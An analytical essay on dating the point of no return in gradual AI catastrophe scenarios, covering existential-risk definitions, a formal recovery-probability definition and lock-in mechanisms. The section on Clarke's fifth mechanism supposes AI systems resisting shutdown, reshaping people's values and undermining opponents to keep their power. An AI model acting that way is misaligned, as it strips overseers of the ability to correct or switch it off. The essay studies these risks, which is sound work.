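# Locating the point of no return in AI catastrophe stories that have no decisive event

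## Catastrophe stories without a turning point

An AI catastrophe story is an account of how artificial intelligence could do humanity lasting, worldwide harm. Some are fiction, and others are research papers that set out a chain of causes. They are useful because readers who can see the steps can ask where someone might interrupt them.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, drew up two such chains. In the one for sudden loss of control, taken from a work of fiction, developers build and deploy a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person. The AI makes bioweapons and drones, and humanity dies out. One agent does the damage, and a reader can identify the moment when people lost. In the chain for gradual loss of control, firms adopt capable AI because it is useful, AI displaces human workers, and people can no longer afford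 what they need to live. Many agents take part, nobody intends the result, and no step looks like a takeover.

Gradual-failure stories, which are built like Chin's gradual chain, are accounts of AI catastrophe in which people lose their influence in many small steps rather than in one event. Human influence here means people's ability to change what economies, states and cultures do by any means they realistically have, including votes, laws, strikes and spending.

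Takeover stories are more familiar than gradual ones, which may make them seem more realistic than they are. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggests that people base their sense of what is realistic partly on films and novels, and so overrate scenarios that make a good story. Bostrom called this good-story bias and thought it a reason to give dull scenarios more credence. That is a reason to consider gradual scenarios, though being dull doesn't make a scenario likely.

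### Existential catastrophe and permanence

Both kinds of story usually claim to end in an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's paper defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Ord omits the word "permanent" but still means that the loss is permanent, and he doesn't count new dark ages, however terrible, as existential catastrophes.

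*The Precipice* sorts these catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into, meaning a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to change: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation continues with little or no value. In a 2019 talk, Ord called the second "a world in ruins" and gave an example of the third, "a world in chains" under a totalitarian regime that keeps itself in power forever. Most gradual-failure stories end, at least at first, in some sort of dystopia where the factories run and people may even live well, but they no longer control the direction of their society.

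These definitions depend on permanence. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be horrible and, for many of its victims, final, but he counted it as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover. Likewise, if people lost most of their say over the economy for thirty years and then won it back, the loss would be dreadful but not an existential catastrophe.

One could define existential catastrophe without requiring permanence. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, Greaves (2023) gives a test case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment and leave no descendants, and after the year 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss of value could be as large as from extinction, so a definition based purely on lost value would count this case. Greaves notes that requiring permanence would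 exclude it, and that there is some reason to want this, because the dangers that actually worry people all make the whole future worse.

A catastrophe can also count as permanent when a small chance of recovery remains. Greaves describes a global dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of around 1% that someone overthrows it, and she still classes its arrival as an existential catastrophe. Ord also allows for a remote chance of recovery. In practice, then, "no return" means that the chance of return has fallen below some level, and anyone who uses the phrase ought to specify that level.

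A gradual-failure story therefore needs an explanation of when the loss became permanent, which a takeover story mostly does not. Extinction is irreversible, so in Chin's sudden chain the event itself proves the loss permanent. In a gradual story, each step is small and can usually be reversed. A ministry that handed its decisions to software can hire officials again, and a parliament can repeal a law. If people could undo the loss at the start but not at the end, something changed in between, and the writer should explain why and roughly when, even if only to within a range of years. Without that explanation, the story describes a decline without showing that it was a catastrophe. Even if a gradual story ends in extinction, where the permanence is obvious, the writer still has to say how long people could have prevented it.

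### Does a catastrophe need a decisive moment?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord as holding that any genuine existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In the same passage, Ord takes "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are bad only when taken together. Read literally, this would give every existential catastrophe a date and rule out gradual failure by definition.

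In 2002, Bostrom had allowed more room for gradual catastrophe. He divided existential risks into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (humanity survives but never develops much further), shrieks (humanity does develop further, but achieves only a very narrow part of what would have been desirable) and whimpers. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation, whose members far exceed present human capacities, drifts "gradually but irrevocably" towards a state in which almost nothing we value is left. One of his examples is a race to colonise space, in which selection favours whoever spends everything on sending out more probes.

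Such a process might take a very long time, but Bostrom argued that it could matter for policy now, because near-term choices may determine whether civilisation goes down a track that leads there inevitably. Once the race has begun, nobody may be able to stop it, and the only workable remedy may be never to start. In his whimper, as in stories about AI replacing people at work, the decisive choice can come long before anything that looks like harm. But his whimper is not about AI replacing workers, and it would be a stretch to cite it as an early version of those stories.

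Other passages of Ord's book, several of which Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects, reduce the contrast between the two philosophers. On climate change, Ord worries less that humanity will end this century than that present actions could make a later disaster almost certain, in which case the present would be "the time of the existential catastrophe". His probabilities for the next hundred years include slow catastrophes only if their point of no return falls within the century. He also compares humanity to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. Nobody suffers at the time, but the damage may already be irreparable.

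Ord and Bostrom both date a slow catastrophe by its lock-in, and "decisive" in Ord's sentence need not mean sudden or even noticeable. But the lock-in may not happen at a single moment. If the chance of recovery falls smoothly over forty years, no moment is decisive. The point of no return can then be dated only by the year in which the chance fell below a threshold chosen in advance, and people who chose different thresholds will name different years.

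Greaves sets out one definition that copes with this, because it asks only whether a catastrophe fell between two dates. Let *V* be the value of the future and E[*V*, *p*ₜ] its expected value, given the objective chances *p*ₜ at time *t*. Let *p*ₜ^X be the same chances adjusted to the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. An existential catastrophe occurs between *t*₁ and a later time *t*₂ if

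E[*V*, *p*ₜ₁] − E[*V*, *p*ₜ₂] > α (E[*V*, *p*ₜ₁] − E[*V*, *p*ₜ₁^X]),

where α is a large fraction; in discussing a related definition she suggests that 50% or 90% would be reasonable. The left side is what humanity lost between the two dates. The bracket on the right is what it would have lost by dying out at the start.

To see how this treats a slow loss, give immediate extinction the value 0 and the future as it stands at *t*₁ the value 100, and set α at 50%. Thirty steps that each remove 2 points leave 40. No single step comes anywhere near the threshold, but the thirty together pass it, so a catastrophe happened between the first step and the last. (Greaves herself leans towards a definition based on an evaluator's evidence, since it is hard to say which level of description, from chemistry to social science, should supply the "objective" chances.)

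### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh defined the two kinds of story as hypotheses about existential risk from AI. On the decisive hypothesis, the risk is that superintelligent AI causes abrupt, large-scale events that lead to extinction or to an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

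The decisive and accumulative cases differ in cause as well as speed. In the decisive case, one AI system affects every domain at once, and nothing restrains it. In the accumulative case, many systems each disturb their own part of the economy, politics or the military, and the disturbances spread and reinforce one another until society can no longer correct itself. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag, with partial recoveries along the way but fragility rising overall. Someone looking for a point of no return could therefore mistake a good year for evidence that the trend had turned. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter on existential risk in general, similarly argues that existential outcomes can arise from interacting processes, many of which would not seem to merit attention as global risks on their own.

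Kasirzadeh cites Ord's sentence about the decisive moment as an endorsement of the decisive view. Ord's remarks on climate change make that reading too strong, because a moment can be decisive without being abrupt. The trigger event is a bigger difficulty for anyone using Kasirzadeh's definition to date a loss. This is the late shock that turns accumulated weakness into visible collapse, and her definition makes it the cause of the unrecoverable collapse. Her own scenario, set around 2040, accordingly ends in a cyberattack on power grids, which would be easy to date. But if society was already too weak to survive any ordinary shock, the loss had become practically unavoidable earlier, and the trigger only revealed it. The definition doesn't settle whether to date the loss to the trigger or to that earlier point, and Kasirzadeh leaves critical thresholds for other work to set.

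She considers the objection that earlier collapses of civilisations were not final for humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains why a collapse might reach everyone, but it does much less to explain why nobody could rebuild afterwards, which is what "unrecoverable" requires.

Historical precedents have the same gap. For gradual loss of control, Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to erase almost $1 trillion in market value. The example fits the pattern of slow entrenchment followed by a sudden shock fairly well, because the move to high-frequency trading took years and the crash took minutes. But the market rebounded within half an hour. Chin's precedent for sudden loss of control, the Chilean coup of 1973, led to a dictatorship that also ended, after 17 years.

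In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the best-known argument for a gradual failure with no trigger. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. As AI replaces people in that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and losses in one system worsen losses in the others. The result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and possibly extinction, without any AI having tried to seize power.

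### Three dates

An argument like that of Kulveit and colleagues involves three dates, and much confusion about gradual failure comes from mixing them up. One is the onset, when human influence starts to fall. Another is the point of no return, after which the people concerned can no longer realistically reverse the fall. (The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also uses this phrase for AI, with a particular group of people in mind.) The third is when the harm becomes visible.

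Suppose that companies and ministries begin handing important decisions to AI in 2030, that by 2045 no coalition of voters, workers or officials could take those decisions back, and that in 2060 pensions stop arriving. Someone who dates the catastrophe to 2030 will give up on fifteen years in which people could still have acted, while someone who dates it to 2060 will include in their plans fifteen years in which it is already too late to act.

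The onset is probably the easiest date to observe. Kulveit and colleagues note that payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, so a long decline from that level would be a plausible early sign. It would show that one kind of influence was shrinking, but not whether people could reverse the decline.

Visible harm can come very late. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks, and growth figures look excellent throughout. Harm may even stay hidden for good. Greaves imagines a "secret lock-in" in which a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance forms, but only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI has made the regime impossible to overthrow. People might rationally go on hoping for the rest of history. In her view the catastrophe happened when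 the dictatorship took over, whether or not the public ever finds out. Similarly, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by Convergence Analysis, writes that there may be no discrete point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. His remark is about recognizing the problem, though, and doesn't address when the loss became permanent.

The dates need not follow the order in the 2030 example. In Bostrom's account of the whimper, the choice that fixes the outcome may come first, before people have lost any influence. Harm can also become visible early, while people can still respond, which is the preferable order. If a story gives only one date, readers cannot tell these cases apart.

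Finding the point of no return takes several steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. The first is to define the point precisely enough that two readers would mean the same thing by it. The next is to test whether the loss is permanent by asking who could still restore human influence, by what means and with what chance of success. A writer then has to decide where in the story the loss occurs and whether the ending needs a trigger event. A forecaster has to estimate a range of dates for a change that nothing visible marks, and turn that range into predictions other people can check. People who might act have to decide when to do so, probably before anyone is sure, and how far to rely on such an uncertain date.

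## Defining the point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people planning around an AI takeover should focus on the day when "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", and that they usually watch for a later one. By "we" he meant the fairly small group of people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe. He thought this day might come years before AIs control governments or monopolise violence, and also before milestones that forecasters often discuss, such as the world economy doubling in four years. He was concerned with career planning, because someone who trains for several years to help later may finish when help no longer makes a difference.

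In one of his three examples, a developer has an unreleased superhuman AI, and nobody knows how to align such a system (get it to pursue the goals its makers intend). Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AIs may take years to conquer the world, but the outcome is already settled.

In another example, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than the techniques for making them safe, and they earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow AI development or keep AI out of positions of power. The risk reducers wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker. The remaining example requires hardly any advanced AI. Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk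 seriously, or the risk reducers have fallen apart as a community.

The example of the weak and narrow AIs comes closest to a gradual-failure story. But in that world, as in the one with the persuasion tools, governments may still be able to restrain AI if they choose to, even though the risk reducers can no longer persuade them to. Saying that the risk reducers have lost this influence is a much weaker claim than saying that humanity cannot recover, so a writer who uses Kokotajlo's date for a story about all of humanity may place the loss too early.

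Near the end of the post, Kokotajlo allowed that influence might disappear over several years rather than in a day, and that the loss might have already begun. He said only that people should keep these possibilities in mind. In a gradual-failure story they are the main case, so it isn't obvious what "the point of no return" refers to.

### The falling ball

When the forum LessWrong reviewed its posts from 2020, one reviewer commented under Kokotajlo's post that people do have to act before an outcome to prevent it, but complained that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a fact about the world. The reviewer argued that it makes sense only relative to a class of interventions. For example, the moment when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on what someone would use to stop it.

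Suppose that someone drops the ball from 20 metres. Ignoring air resistance, its speed after *t* seconds is 9.8*t* metres per second, and it lands after about 2.0 seconds at 19.8 m/s. A net that holds up to 10 m/s must be in place by about 1.0 seconds, when the ball has fallen 5 metres. A net that holds up to 15 m/s can wait until about 1.5 seconds, when the ball is 8.5 metres above the ground. With a net that holds 20 m/s, there is no point of no return before the landing. The ball falls in exactly the same way each time. (The reviewer gave the net's limit as a force, but it is the speed that grows during the fall.)

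The reviewer added that it would be odd to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, since that point depends on the net's strength. Governments have the same problem when choosing emergency powers. The date of the point of no return depends on which powers a ministry has, so the ministry has to work out a date for each set it might have.

The date of the point of no return is objective once the assumptions behind it are fixed. For example, once someone has specified the net, 1.0 seconds is as objective as the time of landing. The reviewer called the date "subjective", in scare quotes, because it depends on those assumptions.

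The reviewer's other objection is more serious for gradual stories. The reviewer expected no usefully identifiable point of no return to exist, because influence over something like AI depends on so many causes. If a historian could identify one event where everything went wrong, that would be surprising and would need an explanation. The loss of the ability to prevent a takeover probably won't have a specific date, even if the takeover itself does.

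A small change to the ball example shows how this can happen. Suppose the net is unlabelled and its strength is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 15 m/s. The chance of a catch is 100% until 1.02 seconds, then falls in a straight line to zero at 1.53 seconds. It passes 90% at 1.07 seconds, 50% at 1.28 and 10% at 1.48. Nothing special happens at any of these last three times, so we again have to choose a threshold to get a single date.

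### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo said he agreed about interventions and had never considered the point of no return an objective fact about the world. He had tied it to a "we", which could be a group or even a single person whose present influence could shrink drastically. Another participant suggested treating the idea as a toy model, like asking whether people fired at an approaching asteroid soon enough rather than whether it has hit the Earth yet. Kokotajlo offered to add such a label, but doubted that a paragraph or two on the subject would have improved the post much.

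They disagreed more about the past. The reviewer argued that someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the loss had already happened, some of it when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant his definition to rule this out. He measures the loss against the influence the group holds now, however much it held five years ago, so the point of no return comes when most of the little that remains is gone.

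Measuring lost influence against its present level makes sense for someone choosing a career, who can only use the influence they still have. It works badly for dating a loss, because the present level keeps changing. Suppose a group's influence halves every five years, and "mostly dried up" means down to a tenth of its present level. In 2030 the group will calculate that it has about 17 years left. In 2040 it will again get about 17 years, and it will keep getting that answer as its influence shrinks to almost nothing. A writer can avoid this by fixing the baseline year or by using an absolute probability threshold.

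Kokotajlo seems to have become dissatisfied with the concept himself. In September 2022 he published a post called *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR is the usual abbreviation for "point of no return"). The concept still seems worth repairing for gradual-failure stories, which depend on the loss being permanent.

### A definition with four blanks

The repaired definition has four blanks for its user to fill in. They are a group *G*, the actions *A* that are realistically open to the group, a recovery *R* that an observer could recognise, and a tolerance θ, which is the smallest chance of recovery that the user still counts as a chance. (Before people have lost anything, keeping it counts as recovery.) Let *V*(*t*) be the highest chance of recovery that the group can reach from time *t*:

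*V*(*t*) = max { P(*R* | *a*, *t*) : *a* in *A*(*t*) }

The point of no return is then the earliest time *T* from which *V* stays below the tolerance:

*V*(*t*) < θ for every *t* ≥ *T*

In the ball example, *G* is the person with the net, *A* is putting the net in place, and *R* is a catch. If the net has a label reading 10 m/s, *V* is 1 until 1.02 seconds and 0 afterwards, so every tolerance gives the same date. If it has no label, *V* falls gradually and the date depends on the tolerance. A point of no return is diffuse if no visible event marks it and people can give only a range of dates for it. It most naturally comes from a gradual fall like this one, but it is also harder to work out because nobody can calculate *V* from a law of physics.

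*V* is a maximum, so it measures the best the group could do, which may be far from what it will do. If a parliament could take back its powers with one vote but will almost certainly never hold that vote, *V* is still high and the parliament hasn't passed a point of no return.

The definition says "stays below" because the best chance can fall below the tolerance and then recover. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path zigzags, so the best chance might dip to 4% in a bad year, climb to 15% after an election and only later fall for good. With a tolerance of 5%, the point of no return is the last time the chance falls below 5%. The drawback is that people living through it can't be sure at the time that a fall is the last one. They can say only that their best chance is below the tolerance and unlikely to recover.

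We can say how unlikely this is if *A* includes whole plans, such as waiting to learn more before acting. People will know more later, but a plan made today can already include using that knowledge, so today's *V* is at least as high as the average of the values *V* might take tomorrow. *V* can still rise through good luck, but large rises are unlikely. By Ville's inequality, if *V* is now *v*, the probability that it ever reaches a higher level *u* is at most *v*/*u*.

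Once people's best chance has fallen to 1%, the probability that it ever returns to 10% is at most one in ten, and the probability that it ever returns to 50% is at most one in fifty. A story in which it does return to 50% therefore describes rare luck, unless the 1% was wrong. It may well have been wrong, because the inequality assumes that the chances are correct and that *A* is complete, and people sometimes discover a means of recovery that nobody had listed.

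### How the choices move the date

The figures below are invented. They give *V*, in per cent, for one imagined world, where recovery means that people regain the share of important decisions they held in 2025. (A numerical model of erosion could produce less arbitrary ones.)

| Group and actions | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, lobbying a coalition of large states for new laws | 12 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
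| One large state, by ordinary law | 40 | 22 | 7 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The coalition, by ordinary law | 80 | 60 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 0.7 |
| The coalition, by law and emergency shutdowns | 90 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 12 | 4 |

This example uses a tolerance of 10% and assumes that the figures never rise again after 2055. The researchers' figure is below 10% by 2035, the single state's by 2040, and the coalition's by 2045 if the coalition keeps to ordinary law.

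The researchers reach their point of no return first because they can act only through the coalition. Their 12% chance in 2030 is a 15% chance of persuading the coalition multiplied by the coalition's own 80% chance. A group in that position can never have a better chance than the group it depends on, and usually has a much worse one. Kokotajlo's date is the one for risk reducers, so it will tend to fall before humanity's. In this world, the gap is at least ten years.

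Emergency shutdowns give the coalition another ten years, from 2045 to 2055. Whether to count them depends on what "realistically open" means, and it is easy to read the phrase so broadly that it becomes useless. One participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out that, on the broadest reading, there is basically no point of no return, because somebody always "could" type in the source code of a friendly superintelligence. They are physically able to do it but don't know what to type. At the other extreme, if *A* contains only what people will actually do, *V* becomes an ordinary forecast rather than a measure of what they could achieve.

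A reasonable rule in between is that an action is open to a group if its members could find it with knowledge they have or could get in time, and could carry it out with any help they could get. This rule settles the source code case, but it leaves open how to treat cases where people could switch the systems off and no longer want to. Some writers treat this unwillingness as a separate, soft point of no return.

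The choice of outcome matters as much. Suppose recovery required only a secure human veto over the most important decisions. The coalition's chance of getting that by ordinary law might be 20% in 2045 and 6% in 2050, which moves its point of no return from 2045 to 2050. Two writers could disagree by five years about the same world because one requires less for recovery. A deadline can also distort the date. If recovery has to happen by 2060 to count, *V* drops to zero in 2060 even in a world where people recover in 2070.

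Lowering the tolerance from 10% to 1% moves the coalition's date under ordinary law from 2045 to 2055. Greaves calls the arrival of the dictatorship in her example an existential catastrophe even though she allows roughly a 1% chance of escape. A tolerance of zero would be too strict for most purposes, since the best chance rarely reaches exactly zero while people are alive. A tolerance of 50% would count a world as lost when people still have nearly even odds of saving it. Between these extremes, the choice depends partly on what the date is for, and giving the date at both 10% and 1% shows readers how much it depends on the tolerance.

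### Low agency and permanent loss

*V* is easy to confuse with two other quantities, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 8 October 2026) defines separately. The paper is a failure-mode analysis, which examines the steps that could lead to a harm and the safeguards that would have to fail.

They write *H*_agency(*t*) for effective human agency at time *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Effective human agency, which is close to human influence, is people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They admit that the scale is uncalibrated and doesn't specify how agency is distributed among people, so assessors might disagree about whether a world where twelve executives decide everything scores high or low.

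Their other quantity, *Q*_agency, is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of agency, given that a specified hazardous process *F* takes place:

*Q*_agency = P(no permanent loss of agency | *F*)

*F* may be a sudden accident or a slow institutional change.

*H* describes the present and *Q* is a forecast, and either can be low without the other. *H* would be low and *Q* high if, after an earthquake, a country handed its ports, hospitals and power grid to AI for two years, under a law that expires automatically and with human staff who keep up their skills. *H* would be high and *Q* low if people still made every major decision themselves but were preparing to connect their economy to systems that they would probably never be able to remove. Bostrom's space race is like this second case, because the fatal choice comes before anyone has lost anything.

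Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither a low *H* nor a low *Q* shows that people have reached an irreversible endpoint. Showing that requires explaining why people have no realistic means of restoring their agency and won't regain any. In their sketch of gradual disempowerment, people transfer authority to AI and their agency erodes, but the point of no return comes at a later stage, when they lose the means of restoring it.

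*V* and *Q* also differ because *Q* accounts for what people are likely to do, while *V* assumes they do the best they can. For humanity as a whole, and for the same outcome, *V* cannot be lower than *Q*, but it can be much higher. Suppose that *H* has fallen to 0.3 and forecasters put *Q* at 10%, while *V* is 60% because a coalition could still take the decisions back if it formed. It would be accurate to report that people will probably lose control for ever, but false to say that it is too late, and saying so might discourage people from forming the coalition.

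Sienicki and Sienicki write that a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish that a collapse is irreversible, which seems to count against any definition that uses a tolerance. Whether a collapse is irreversible depends on what happens afterwards, and a probability expresses uncertainty about that. If people in a hundred collapsed worlds did their best, and this gave each world a 1% chance of recovery, about one world would recover, and its loss would never have been permanent.

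The requirement that *V* stay below the tolerance deals with this. If people do recover, their chance of recovery rose to certainty instead of staying below 1%, so they hadn't passed the point of no return. Anyone who said they had passed it made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong. A writer can instead date the loss to the first time *V* falls below the tolerance, but should then say "almost certainly lost" instead of "irreversible".

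On this definition, a loss can last forever without having a point of no return. People might always be able to recover but never do so, because every generation declines to try. Some readers will find this odd, but the distinction is useful because in such a world it is always worth trying to change people's minds.

### Is there an exact date?

Even if somebody knew *V* for every group and every set of actions, the point of no return would not have an exact date, because the words in the blanks are vague. A general strike may be a realistic option in one decade and unrealistic two decades later, without any single year in which it stopped being realistic. "Recovery" is vague in the same way.

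Philosophers call this the sorites puzzle, after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet someone who keeps taking grains ends up without one. Likewise, handing one more decision to an AI never seems to make a reversible loss irreversible, but handing over enough of them may.

In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson argued that vague words have exact boundaries which nobody can know. On his view, there is a particular grain whose removal ends a heap. The way people use the word "heap" determines which grain it is, but in a way too complicated and too sensitive to small changes in usage for anyone to trace. Williamson also argued that knowledge needs a margin for error. A person can know that a loss is still reversible today only if the same belief would also have been true in very similar cases, and right beside the boundary it would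 have been false in some of them. On this view, there is a last day on which people could have recovered, and nobody living through it could know that it was the last.

Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), deny that the boundary has any one location. They consider all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. A sentence is true if all of them make it true, false if all of them make it false, and otherwise neither. Suppose the only open question about the coalition is how drastic a shutdown can be and still count as realistic, and acceptable answers put the point of no return anywhere from 2045 to 2055. Then "they had passed it by 2040" is false, "they had passed it by 2060" is true, and "they had passed it by 2048" is neither.

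This has the strange consequence, which critics often raise, that "There was a year in which they passed it" is true, because every acceptable reading supplies a year, even though it isn't true of any particular year that they passed it then. Williamson avoids this oddity, but he has to accept that there is a fact about the word "realistic" that nobody could ever discover.

A scenario writer doesn't have to choose between the theories. On both, people can know that some years are too early and others too late, but no character in the story can justifiably say that humanity lost its last chance on a particular day, such as 14 March 2047. The most anyone can justifiably give is a range of dates. The ends of the range will also be a little vague, so it is better to make it slightly too wide than slightly too narrow.

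The theories differ over what the width of the range means. If Williamson is right, all of it reflects ignorance, and it makes sense to say there is a 60% chance that the true date falls before 2050. If the supervaluationists are right, part of it reflects unsettled wording. Knowing more about the world wouldn't shrink that part, and it is doubtful whether probabilities apply to it.

A writer can avoid this dispute by defining the point of no return before estimating its date. The definition should fix the group, the actions, the outcome and the tolerance, leaving probabilities only for what is still unknown about the world. If two definitions both seem acceptable, each should get its own range of dates. If the date were 2045 for ordinary law and 2055 for emergency shutdowns, the average of 2050 would be wrong for both.

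## Testing whether lost influence could be regained

A writer who says that humanity's best chance of recovery fell below some level and stayed there has to explain what kept it there. A loss is permanent only if whatever takes away people's influence also takes away their means of recovering it.

### The protection of being useful

Kulveit and colleagues describe one way this could happen. People get some protection from being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Nobody has to organise this protection, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect it matters more than votes or boycotts.

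A firm that depends on its staff has to pay them, and they spend their wages on things they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so a large part of the economy responds to what people want without anyone planning it. If AI does the work instead, workers no longer receive most of the money. They can't hurt a firm by striking, and their purchases and boycotts have less effect because they have less to spend.

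Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have a reason to educate and listen to them. A government funded by AI profits would be more like a rentier state, which lives on something like oil revenue. Such a state has less reason to please ordinary citizens, and it can spend the money on keeping elites and the army loyal.

Even a dictator depends on people to staff the police and the army. Those people can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt, and a government that badly mistreats the population it recruits from risks this. Automated forces would remove this check, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew.

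People can also use strikes, tax revolts and mutinies to regain influence, so if the economy and the state stop relying on them, they lose influence and have a harder time winning it back. Kulveit and colleagues note that even in history's worst episodes the economy and the state relied on people, so people kept some influence. Systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, but a system that runs without people could go on failing to meet those needs indefinitely.

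The comparison with oil states supports only part of this argument. They show what can happen when a government stops relying on its taxpayers, but they still employ human soldiers, officials and engineers. No country has yet stopped relying on its workers and soldiers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy part of society cannot be relied on to repair a damaged one, because the links between economies, states and cultures carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. Voters might tax AI companies, for example, but those companies could use their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. The resulting laws and attitudes could then raise the AI companies' profits further.

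Repairs can also create new weaknesses, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifted burdens. Their main example is redistribution by the state. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People keep their standard of living, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer relies on their taxes. A protester might then risk their whole income rather than a day's wages. Redistribution may still be the right policy, but a story in which a basic income solves the problem should explain why the government keeps paying people it no longer relies on.

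Although Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss "effectively irreversible", their research priorities include identifying which thresholds, once crossed, leave human influence critically compromised. They explain why recovery would be hard once AI had replaced people nearly everywhere, but not how much replacement it would take to make recovery that hard. Influence may not fall steadily as AI replaces people. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete. The people who still do essential work in those early years might have more bargaining power than they have today.

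### Clarke's five lock-in mechanisms

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) examines a story by Christiano in which AI systems across society pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as less reported crime in place of safety. Clarke asks why people wouldn't simply change course and lists five mechanisms that could lock that world in.

Competition is one of them. A police chief who gives up a biased prediction algorithm may have to report more crime and lose the job, unless other departments give up their algorithms too. Another is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from AI lobby against restrictions. Clarke mentions the $17 million Facebook spent lobbying the US government in 2019. Ambiguity also delays action, because the measured figures keep improving while people who think something has gone wrong may have only a vague sense of it as evidence.

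The fourth mechanism is dependency. Clarke asks the reader to imagine researchers discovering that electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. People would modify the grid and attack the research, but they would be very unlikely to give up electricity, because doing so would destabilise society. Dependence on AI could be deeper, because people would also lose their skills. If most doctors and lawyers were AIs, governments would close most medical and law schools to save money.

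Losing skills slows recovery less than one might expect, as long as some people still have them. If each trained person can train one newcomer a year, the number of trained people doubles every year. A country that needs 40,000 tax officials and has kept 2,000 would have enough after a little over four years. If it had kept only 200, it would need a little under eight. The AI systems could go on collecting taxes in the meantime. Dependency therefore explains a long and expensive delay, but influence would probably be lost permanently only if someone or something blocked the retraining.

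That is Clarke's fifth mechanism, opposition, which takes two forms. The first extends ambiguity. AI systems that pursue good figures for health, security and life satisfaction will produce them, and as the systems become more persuasive, they may also change what people value and believe. The second is direct resistance. Switching off the systems that raise the public's reported sense of security would lower that figure, so a system pursuing it has an incentive to prevent the shutdown.

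How much a system could do to stop people from regaining influence depends on how general it is. A narrow police AI that tries to minimise complaints by the end of each day might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it would not run a ten-year campaign against its critics. A more general system could split its opponents' attention across many issues, cut funding for research into better AI, or undermine the leaders of the opposition.

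In its strong form, this mechanism involves an AI that acts against people to keep its power, which gradual-failure stories usually leave out. A writer who wants to avoid that can have the resistance come from people instead, such as shareholders, officials and pensioners whose incomes come from the AI economy and who may sincerely oppose a change of course.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah commented under the post that he expected lock-in because of dependency and opposition, and that the other mechanisms mattered less. The arithmetic of retraining suggests that opposition is the main reason to expect it.

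Clarke also looked for precedents. Competition, lobbying and ambiguity delayed action on climate change until some damage was irreversible, although the reasons it can't be reversed are physical. Farming may have made life worse for thousands of years by bringing epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet. But farming communities grew larger and displaced foragers, and after a few generations the farmers were too numerous and had lost too many of the old skills to return to foraging.

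The closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand, which Shah also found quite analogous. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They mostly welcomed early contact with the British, and trade made them better off. Each tribe had reason to sell land for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But together the sales weakened all the tribes by making room for more settlers. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements about land use, confiscated land under an act of 1863 and fought wars. By 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Clarke describes Māori values since then as one influence among many,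 and not a particularly strong one.

The case shows how a means of recovery can stop working. Early on, the tribes might have kept control by jointly refusing to sell land. Once the British were willing to take it by force, refusing would no longer have been enough. But the British were a distinct group with its own aims and an empire behind it, and Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require such an opponent.

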